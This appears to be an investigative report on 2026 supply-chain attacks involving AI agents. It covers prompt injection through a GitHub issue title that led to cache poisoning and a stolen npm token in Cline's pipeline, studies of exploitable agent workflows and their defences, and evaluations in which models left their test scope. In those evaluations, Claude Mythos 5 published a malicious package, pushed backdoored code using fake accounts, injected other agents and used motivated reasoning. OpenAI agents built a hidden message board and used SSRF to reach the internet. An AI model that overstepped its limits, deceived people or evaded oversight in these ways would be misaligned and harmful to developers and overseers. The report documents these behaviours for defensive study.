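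Six weeks later, on 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace delivered tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that the attacker used a stolen credential to place the copies directly in the cache from which the marketplace serves downloads. The attacker did not compromise Anthropic, and Open VSX, the public registry that supplies the marketplace, never held the malware, so checking each download against the original on Open VSX would have exposed the swap.

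At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions. Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, says the extension sent details of the computer to the attacker and tried to install a remote-access backdoor. The backdoor failed on most machines because the extension lacked administrator rights, but it still left files that uninstalling the extension would not remove. The notice named one malicious version, and the update two weeks later added a second.

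The attack began with records of old agent sessions, mostly from 2025, that Cursor had shared with Fireworks AI, an outside company that trained and ran models for it. After Fireworks exposed an access key, the attacker copied the records and found working credentials in a few of them. The attacker used those credentials to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, and eventually used data from those tools to reach the marketplace.

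An agent's record can easily contain such secrets because it includes the output of the commands the agent ran. A company that keeps these records for training is also storing some of its customers' passwords and keys unless it removes them first. Cursor says fewer than 0.01% of customers had such credentials exposed, but that was enough for the attacker. Cursor has since replaced the exposed credentials, rebuilt the marketplace and cut off Fireworks' access to its data.

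### Did stricter registries push attackers towards agents?

Intel 471, a cybercrime research company, reviewed ten months of supply-chain attacks up to June 2026. According to Expert Insights, Intel 471 found that while registries were restricting install scripts and long-lived publishing tokens, attackers were already probing build processes, how packages load at runtime, and the configuration files of editors and agents. Intel 471 expects these restrictions to make the older methods less reliable and agents to attract more attention from attackers.

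The cases fit the second half of this account better than the first. Attackers did take an interest in agents, but it began before most of the new rules. The Nx malware ran agents in August 2025, and SANDWORM_MODE changed assistants' settings in February 2026, two months before npm introduced its minimum-age setting for new releases. By then, agents were common on developers' machines and had access to valuable credentials, which would have made them attractive targets whatever the registries did.

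The clearest signs that attackers are adapting to registry rules come from attacks unrelated to agents. In June 2026, the attackers behind the IronWorm campaigns gained publishing rights by abusing the link between GitHub and npm that lets a project publish without a stored token. Nx had adopted this mechanism after its own attack. In May, attackers who compromised the npm package node-ipc avoided install scripts, and their code ran only when a program loaded the package. In March, others deceived the lead maintainer of Axios, another npm package, into giving up credentials.

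Attackers still use malicious packages. The planted file that Forever Security found was a new way to deliver an old kind of malicious npm package, and the worms still spread mainly by publishing infected versions. Attackers seem to have added agent and editor files to their existing methods. Expert Insights' summary of the Intel 471 report does not include a count of attacks by method over time, which would be needed to show that attackers had moved from packages to these files.

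## The Cline release and agents inside build pipelines

On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, on npm. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, a second AI agent that the user had not asked for. The publisher used a stolen npm token. The theft appears to have started with a GitHub issue (a bug report or request that anyone can post on a project's page). Cline's maintainers had set up an AI agent to sort incoming issues, and this issue's title contained instructions for that agent.

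The malware in the Nx attack used agents on its victims' machines, whereas Cline ran its sorting agent in its own build pipeline.

### How an issue could affect a release

Cline's pipeline runs on GitHub Actions, a service that responds to events, such as a new issue, by running the steps in a file called a workflow. On 21 December 2025, the maintainers added a workflow that started Anthropic's Claude Code for each new issue. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), any GitHub user could trigger the agent, and the agent could run shell commands. The workflow also copied the issue's title into the agent's instructions, so a stranger could write part of them.

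In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes testing this attack on a copy of the project. In every attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 followed a planted instruction and installed a package Khan had chosen. The package's install script ran before the model could inspect it.

The sorting workflow could read the code and write to issues, and the only secret it held directly was a key for Anthropic's service. But it shared a build cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test releases. A build cache stores files, such as downloaded packages, so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. GitHub gives workflows on a project's main branch access to the same cache, even if their files don't refer to it, so a maintainer who read the sorting workflow would have seen nothing that connected it to releases.

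Someone who controlled the agent could tamper with the cached files, an attack called cache poisoning. The nightly workflow would then load those files while it had access to the project's publishing tokens.

### Fixed steps and an agent that chooses its own

Engineers designed build pipelines to run steps that maintainers had written in advance. That makes sharing a cache less risky, because workflows on the main branch run code the maintainers have accepted. The sorting workflow also had a fixed list of steps, but one of them was an agent with a shell, whose actions depended on text from the public. An attacker could therefore open an issue to do what had previously required getting code into the project or taking over a maintainer's account. Khan points out that each weakness in the chain was already well known and that the danger came from combining them.

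Outsiders could also attack older pipelines through text they submitted, but developers can prevent an injection flaw like the one in Nx's pipeline by making the system treat that text only as data. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is not enough for an agent. The attacker does not need to write a valid command, because the model interprets ordinary language and writes the command itself.

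A model without any tools can cause a similar problem if a later step trusts its answer. In OpenAI's Codex project, a workflow gave a model the title and text of each new issue and asked it to choose labels. A second job then applied whatever labels it returned. The worst result may be a mislabelled issue, but other projects pass a model's answer to scripts that can do more than apply labels.

### What the workflows shared

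Khan's recommendations and Cline's later changes point to several places where a separation would have limited the damage.

Anthropic's software lets a project choose which users without write access can start the agent, and Cline had allowed everyone. A narrower setting would have kept the attacker's issue from reaching the agent, but it would also have made the agent much less useful, since most issues come from outsiders.

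The agent also had more tools than its job required. Sorting issues requires only reading files and using a few GitHub functions, but this agent could also run any command, edit files and browse the web. Without the shell and editing tools, it could still have given a misleading reply to an issue, but it could not have run the attacker's code.

Separating the caches would have blocked the known route from the agent to the publishing tokens. Khan advises projects not to use any cache in workflows that hold such tokens, which adds a few minutes to each build.

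The nightly and stable releases also shared publishing rights. The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, the two extension marketplaces Cline used, tie each token to a publisher, and Cline published both kinds of release under one identity. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for both. A stolen nightly token could therefore publish a stable release. If nightly releases had used a separate identity and package name, the theft would have endangered only people who had chosen to test unfinished versions.

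Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval. That requirement applied to Cline's own workflow, and someone with the token could publish to npm without using the workflow.

### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan followed up on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February but received only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. The quick fix suggests that the delay came from how Cline handled reports rather than from technical difficulty. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

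By then an attacker had probably used the flaw. *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, a forensic account, traces the attack to an issue opened on 28 January, whose title matched Khan's test. Khan also found suspicious failures in the nightly release workflow between 31 January and 3 February, but could not be sure at the time that the attacker had got in through the sorting agent. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the attacker found Khan's public demonstration before Khan announced it. The visible test therefore seems to have helped the attacker, but the announcement didn't set off the attack. Cline had 27 days to switch the workflow off between the first report and the 28 January issue.

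Cline then replaced its tokens for the two extension marketplaces but made a second mistake on npm, where it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working credentials for npm and Open VSX, and Khan passed the warning on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every token. It had checked npm's list of the organisation's tokens, which showed none active but omitted the exposed one, so trying the old token would have been a better test.

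At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 am and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30 am. It also revoked the right token and admitted the error to Khan. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, by the security company grith, dates Cline's discovery of the error to 11 February, but Cline's letters to Khan contradict this.

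The figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, by Likhith (2026) of the monitoring company StepSecurity. Downloads do not equal compromised machines, since one build pipeline can install a package many times. StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes, partly because it lacked the provenance record that earlier releases carried. As with Nx, a one-day cooldown on installing new versions would have blocked this release.

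Cline describes the added software as benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the Cline program was unchanged. Likhith considers it dangerous because OpenClaw can run commands and stay active in the background. Endor Labs researcher Henrik Plate told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service. Plate's assessment fits the known facts better, but the harm was small only because of what the attacker chose to publish. Cline's editor extensions, which had more than five million installs, were unaffected, and an audit found no unauthorised releases from before 9 February.

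### What Cline changed

Cline removed the workflows that used AI to review issues and pull requests, and stopped using caches in workflows that handle credentials. grith lists further changes from the post-mortem, including checks that replaced tokens no longer work, a formal process with deadlines for handling vulnerability reports, and outside audits of the pipeline. Like Nx, Cline also moved its npm releases to credentials tied to its build pipeline.

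grith argues that this last change alone would have prevented the attack. That is true only if the project also turns off publishing with ordinary tokens, as Plate advises. Likhith found that earlier releases had already used the newer method, and the stolen token worked anyway. The registry's own reforms did not help either. In December 2025, GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* announced the end of npm's oldest kind of token and made two-factor authentication the default for new packages, but existing packages kept their settings.

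### How many public workflows are exposed

The best count comes from an analysis of 13,392 workflows in 10,792 GitHub repositories, which Wang, Hou and colleagues published in May 2026. Every workflow used an action (GitHub's term for a ready-made component) that connected it to a language model. The researchers built a program that traces text from issues, pull requests and comments through each workflow file to find places where the text reaches an agent, or where a model's answer reaches a script that can change something. The program then discards cases where a rule keeps outsiders from starting the workflow.

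Outsiders' text had such a path in 881 workflows, and an effective rule blocked it in 362 of them. The researchers reviewed the other 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows in the study. Of these, 343 were previously unknown. Others had already reported the remaining 153, but nobody had fixed them.

Only 103 of the 496 involved an agent with tools reading a stranger's text, as in Cline's case. In most of the others, a script acted on a model's answer. The rate also varied greatly with the action used. The shares below are calculated from the study's counts.

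| Action | Workflows using it | Judged exploitable | Share | Could limit who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| Anthropic's claude-code-base-action | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
| OpenAI's codex-action | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| Anthropic's claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

The two actions with built-in limits did far better, although people may also use them for different jobs. Copying probably explains part of GitHub's high figure. Seven of the 26 workflows whose maintainers replied to the researchers had the same file name, summary.yml, which suggests a common template. Built-in limits protected 335 of the 362 safe workflows, while only 56 had an effective rule that the project had written itself (some had both).

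The researchers classified cases as "exploitable" from the files, without attacking the projects. Some attacks might fail in practice, and many would only let an outsider change a label or post a comment. In 307 cases, however, the outsider's text could influence commands or other tools. The program also missed some vulnerable workflows, and the study left out workflows that start an agent without a ready-made action.

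The researchers had the same difficulty as Khan in reporting the flaws. They prioritized 187 cases in projects that appeared to be in use, but found no private way to report 102 of them. They formally reported the other 85 and had received 26 replies by the time they published.

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) examined about 197,000 active repositories in October 2026 and found 9,265 current workflows that run or configure a coding agent. Among those triggered by issues or comments, 85% restricted who could start them, but only 19% specified what the workflow's access token could do. The rest rely on default permissions, which may be broader than the job needs.

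The 85% can't be compared directly with the 41% of risky workflows that Wang, Hou and colleagues found protected in their earlier study. They counted only workflows in which public text had a path to something harmful, and they checked whether each rule worked. Ogenrwot and colleagues recorded that a restriction existed without judging whether it worked.

### Newer models and the safeguards on offer

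*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on real workflows in temporary repositories created for the study. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google resisted every attempt to steer them through the text of an issue or pull request. This is encouraging, but each attack ran only five times, and five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 43%. Results also depend heavily on the particular attack. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instruction in Khan's test every time, while two other Claude models from the same generation resisted the attacks in *GitInject*.

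Instruction files were a bigger problem, because some workflows load them from the pull request the agent is reviewing. Both attacks of this kind worked on seven of the nine models, but not on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. In one test, Claude missed a security flaw that it had reported when the instruction file was absent. The companies have since released newer models.

The researchers also tested several safeguards against nine attacks and counted how many of five ordinary review tasks still worked with each safeguard in place.

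| Safeguard | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks that still worked (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Not storing the repository's access token in the working folder | 6 | 5 |
| Giving the agent fewer tools | 5 | 4 |
| Removing the file type used for instruction files | 3 | 4 |
| The three measures above together | 2 | 4 |
| Running only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four measures | 0 | 3 |

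Limiting the agent to trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders, but it also means that outsiders cannot use the agent. The first measure does not have this drawback, but it would not have protected Cline, where the attacker went through the cache.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's main GitHub actions now include controls on who can start the agent, and both can restrict its answers to a set format, such as a choice from a fixed list of labels. Google corrected its example workflow after Wang, Hou and colleagues showed it was vulnerable. GitHub withholds a project's secrets from workflows that an outsider's pull request starts through the ordinary trigger, but a project can choose a different trigger that makes the secrets available. Ogenrwot and colleagues found 327 agent workflows that use such a trigger, and only 55% of these restrict who can start them.

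GitHub also offers its own format, GitHub Agentic Workflows, in which a project declares the agent's tools, permitted outputs and network access. It accounted for 27% of new agent workflows in the third quarter of 2026, up from almost none in spring 2025. About half of the projects' specifications set their own network rules.

Wang, Hou and colleagues advise projects to give the agent only an issue's number and let it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps a stranger's text out of the maintainers' instructions, but the model still reads that text. Screening for suspicious text is also difficult, because *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found that most hidden text aimed at AI on GitHub comes from projects directing their own agents. A project can also require a maintainer to approve each run. Isbarov and colleagues note that this blocks an attack only if the maintainer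 rejects the run, since an approved run exposes the agent to the same text.

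## Tests in which agents attacked public software projects

In two sets of security tests in 2026, an agent attacked public software that nobody had directed it to attack, whereas in the Nx and Cline attacks a person chose the target and supplied the malicious instructions. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can hack by asking it to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 looked for a way to the flag outside the practice network. In one test it published a malicious package on PyPI, and in another it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project.

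### A malicious package on PyPI

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and reached the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems. One was the PyPI case. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as an exercise's fictional target. In the third, an internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the application was real.

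An outside company, Irregular, supplied the test environment for all three. According to the instructions it received, the model was in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, the environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company noticed until the review.

Mythos 5's exercise included a document instructing a fictional company's employees to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model reasoned that if it published a package under that name, the company's machines would install it and run its code. Anthropic does not know whether the exercise's designers intended this solution, but considers it plausible. Slopsquatting exploits the same weakness, but uses package names invented by models.

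The model settled on the plan within the first 70 of the run's 1,881 actions and published the package more than 1,300 actions later. It spent most of the time in between trying to meet PyPI's publishing requirements. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that the registry was real.

The package ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic later said it believed all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware, so there is no known case of a developer installing it. One company's scanner exposed its credentials during the installation, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database. The model had not targeted or identified the company before uploading the package.

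According to Anthropic, PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. Anthropic reported in July that the package was online for roughly one hour, and in September that PyPI removed it within an hour. Mythos 5 published three versions, so the time from the first upload to the last removal could be longer. A man in Vienna may also have played a part. *Edition 14* of a journalist's newsletter (Hakan, 2026) links to a story in the newspaper Der Standard whose headline credits him with stopping the software. Both accounts could be true if his report triggered the automatic removal.

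Mythos 5 continued after the removal and was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out. Anthropic learned of the attack only from its review, and the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a similar case on 4 August. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models in late July. This time the institute gave the agents internet access deliberately, because they needed to download tools and it wanted to test their abilities under realistic conditions. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block help with hacking.

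The institute had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. It had thought such instructions unnecessary for models that had been through alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made it seem to the agent that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond the permitted scope. This may have encouraged the attacks, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

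The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none. These numbers are a poor guide to how often an agent would take such actions, because most of the 19 came from one agent's continuous effort. The runs also affected each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing what it had set up, and later agents found and used them.

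In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a publicly used open-source project and created several fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. It also attempted prompt injection against other agents by planting text meant to make other people's AI coding tools run malicious code. The effort lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). When the maintainer objected, the model replied that the warning was unfair, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. The model also tried to make its earlier activity look harmless.

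The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment built for such code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says some of the actions had limited effects.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the run within minutes, found the malicious contribution and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier, on 25 July. The monitoring covered the institute's systems in general, and nobody was watching what the agents did during the exercise.

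GitHub then helped remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. The institute now requires a reason for giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in these tests. It is also adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each exercise can be solved within its scope.

### A fault in the test or a fault in the model

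Anthropic at first blamed its incidents mostly on the test, describing them in July as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The model was told in the prompt that there was no internet, so it treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise. On this view, the model acted acceptably given what it believed, and the remedy was to close the connection or correct the prompt.

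The run's record already contained some evidence against this. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the environment was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. When scanners began installing the package, it described them as scripted actors.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) withdrew the July explanation. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements. It now described two faults in the model: biased reasoning, meaning a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

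To test for bias, the researchers took the outputs the model had received during the run and showed each one separately to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of cases. It had described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the remaining 27%. Bias may not explain all of this gap. The copies were answering a direct question, and they had not seen the prompt, which said there was no internet access and so gave the original model a reason to doubt that the outputs were real.

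The results of a second experiment are harder to explain by the model's false belief that the environment was not real. The researchers restarted the run just before the model committed to uploading the package, and edited the preceding output to make the environment look more real. The share of replays in which the model said the environment might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without the edits. If the false belief had been driving the attack, weakening it should have made the attack less common.

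Mythos 5 abandoned its original plan when it was certain that the target was real, but a strong suspicion was not enough to stop it. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model never went on with the plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

Anthropic also found that the model became harder to stop as it kept working. When a reminder that only the named systems were in scope was the last thing in its context, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. This fell to 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. When asked shortly after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged possible real-world effects up to 88% of the time, but it almost never did so by the time it published the package.

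The researchers also tried to read the model's internal state. They found weak signs of doubts that it had not written down, but they consider this evidence inconclusive. They searched its training for a cause and did not find a definitive one.

The institute's tests make the July explanation even less convincing. In Anthropic's test, the model could rely on a false statement about the internet, but in the institute's tests the connection was intentional, and the same model again treated real people as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, examined these runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". In September, Anthropic had judged its own incidents less harshly, reporting that Claude had not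 tried to conceal what it did or to coordinate with other agents, both of which happened in the institute's tests.

Operational failures still made the harm possible, because neither attack could have reached anyone if the practice networks had been sealed, whatever the model's reasoning. Those failures do not explain why the model chose to attack. Anthropic's replays suggest that it acted recklessly and used biased reasoning to justify doing so.

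### The institute's replay

The institute published its own follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), on the same day as Anthropic's October assessment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments, which tested how much evidence it would take to make the model leave the maintainer alone.

When an agent's text grows too long, the software around the model replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced words that wrongly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, while another program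 without internet access invented realistic responses to its commands. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person. They ran 225 replays per model, 25 at each of nine levels of added information.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in all 25 replays with 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The attack counts include preparing an attack, which is less serious than carrying one out.

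This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement ended the upload, but where the statements appeared may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the output the model had just received, whereas the institute's facts were in a long summary of earlier work. Anthropic's own reminders also became less effective within a few turns. An operator who wants to restrain an agent during a long task should probably repeat the limits rather than rely on a summary to preserve them.

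Six of the seven models in the main comparison often kept attacking in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack at all. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

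The researchers also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated, and listed 15 kinds that did not support the conclusion. The most common, which appeared in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding agent, though many human developers keep such files. Mythos 5 gave more of these bad reasons than the other models did, including less capable ones, and all of the bad reasons favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they could not test this because they had no access to the training process. Anthropic, which had access, found some biased reasoning in its training records but no sign that it increased during training.

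### Whether newer models behave better

The institute then wrote 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the July attack was a fluke. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking exercise, and the model could reach an outsider, such as an open-source maintainer, who had no connection to the exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

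| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
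| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered anything, mostly because it found no workable way to do so. A more capable model with the same tendencies might succeed. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% could also be too low. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated. The institute points out that the attacks were still outside the task's scope.

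Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 look far better. Anthropic's and the institute's published explanations for the improvement are closer than XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) suggests. The article describes a disagreement over whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Anthropic found that adding alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning, which supports the training explanation, but it presents that explanation as a hypothesis about its newer models. The institute says it cannot tell which explanation is right. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while its successors did so much more often. A model that suspects such a test generally does not attack.

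The results also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's replication, where the exercise had no solution within its scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. For the latter two, that is at least 30 times the institute's rates of 1% and 0.3%. The two sets of figures measure different things, but the institute's rates are clearly not upper limits. In Anthropic's version, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true.

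METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to review both sets of incidents.

### What the missing safeguards say about ordinary use

Both sets of tests ran without the cyber classifiers that Anthropic includes with models for general release, so they do not show that a customer's agent could have completed the attacks. In September Anthropic tested its safeguards on records of its incidents. It found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked all three original incidents, and that the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Anthropic was testing its own products on cases it already knew about, so the results probably overstate somewhat how well the safeguards work.

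An Anthropic monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. A company that relies on such a monitor also needs one that checks what the agent did.

Safety training did not reliably keep Mythos 5 from attacking outsiders in these tests. Anthropic's July report stressed that the models still had this training, unlike versions the company sometimes uses in testing. Classifiers can block an attack, but they do not make the model less inclined to attempt one, and they offer no protection when a customer runs the model without them. The institute says the configurations it tested are not commercially available. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation and without Fable 5's classifiers, so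 some approved customers may be running something close to what the institute tested.

The bigger difference from ordinary use is that the model was told to break into something in both exercises, whereas a developer who asks for a spreadsheet export gives no such instruction. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and the institute says its findings may not extend beyond hacking exercises. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as these four. The search is only weak evidence about customers, because the sources Anthropic names are mainly its own tests and training environments.

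Coding agents face some of the same conditions. They run for hours, lose details when the software summarises their text, and meet obstacles such as a blocked download. Neither investigation tested whether Mythos 5 would attack an outsider to get a build working. Until someone tests this, it would be wrong to apply the rates from these exercises to coding agents or to assume that their rate is zero.

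### Who the defenders expected

PyPI's requirements for new accounts deter abuse because they take people time and effort to meet, but they work less well against an agent that can keep trying for more than a thousand actions. The package was removed quickly, within about an hour, so a team with a one-day cooldown on new packages would never have installed it. But the companies that help find malware cannot wait a day, because their scanners have to install packages while they are new.

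The scanner that exposed its credentials belonged to a company that was looking for malicious packages, so the company must have expected some to be hostile. Anthropic at first believed that the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, but in September it described all 15 systems as installing packages in sandboxes. These accounts could both be true if the sandbox limited the damage the code could do but still let it read the credentials. The company had little time to replace them, since Mythos 5 collected and used them within about 110 actions of its last upload. A scanner that runs unknown code should not hold credentials that work on other systems.

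Open-source maintainers expect contributions from strangers, and support from other users can make a stranger's code seem more trustworthy. Fake accounts can supply that support if maintainers assume each account belongs to a different person. The maintainer in UK AISI's case still refused the code, but the institute notes that in several instances the agent was only narrowly stopped by human vigilance, and no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable one. A project that lets an agent decide which code to accept would lose the protection of human vigilance, and Mythos 5 did try to manipulate other people's coding tools.

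Mythos 5 also wrongly doubted that the maintainer was real. Its reasons included the instruction file, a profile that mentioned AI tools, and code changes that were accepted within about a minute. The last two are normal for a person who works with a coding agent, and they will become more common as more maintainers use one.

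## How OpenAI's agents misused a package server

The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's review began on a server meant only to supply software packages. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how agents in training and testing used this server to leave notes for one another, then to reach the internet, and in July to break into Hugging Face's production systems. No outsider directed the agents, and the earliest misuse came during ordinary office and research tasks. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, attacked outsiders only in exercises in which it was told to hack something. OpenAI's account is therefore evidence that an agent may attack the systems around it without being asked to, although the agents involved were experimental models in training.

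### One server and one shared credential

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and processes. An agent in a container typically has a command line, Python and a way to install packages. Network rules varied by task, but many containers had no direct internet access. Agents installed packages through Artifactory, a package proxy from the company JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. OpenAI did this to reduce direct contact with the internet and make installs more reliable. Some tasks could also use a second server, WebCache, which fetched web pages under centrally set rules.

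In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing packages. A package proxy needs internet access to fetch packages, so every agent that could install a package could also send requests to a machine that was online. The isolation depended on Artifactory doing nothing for the agents except delivering packages.

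Many containers logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. OpenAI calls it a "reader" credential in its table of events, but it evidently also let agents store files. Agents that were supposed to work alone could therefore write to the same place. A shared login also makes it harder to tell from a server's records which agent did what.

### Notes for other agents

On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete. The task referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent could not open without internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to get online through server-side request forgery against Artifactory. The attempt failed, but in the process the agent wrote a file to the server. The table of events also lists a file from 20 April, so agents had written to the server at least once before.

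On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It reasoned that an agent in a different container might have the file, and left a note on Artifactory asking for it. From the next day, other agents exploring the server found such notes and added their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

The board relied on the credential OpenAI had given the agents, and the server stored their files as it would for any user with permission. The agents did not need to exploit a vulnerability, so a monitoring tool that looks for known attacks would have had little to detect.

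OpenAI trains some models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool. It believes this training carried over to tasks where the tool was switched off. In rare cases, agents in training learned to communicate through whatever shared system they could find, and training then reinforced the behaviour.

### From notes to administrator rights

On 26 May, agents used server-side request forgery to make Artifactory send requests to the internet for them, relying partly on information from the board. It is unclear whether the agents could reach any outside host at first. The table of events describes the 26 May request as proof that they could, but gives 4 June as the date of the first request to an arbitrary destination.

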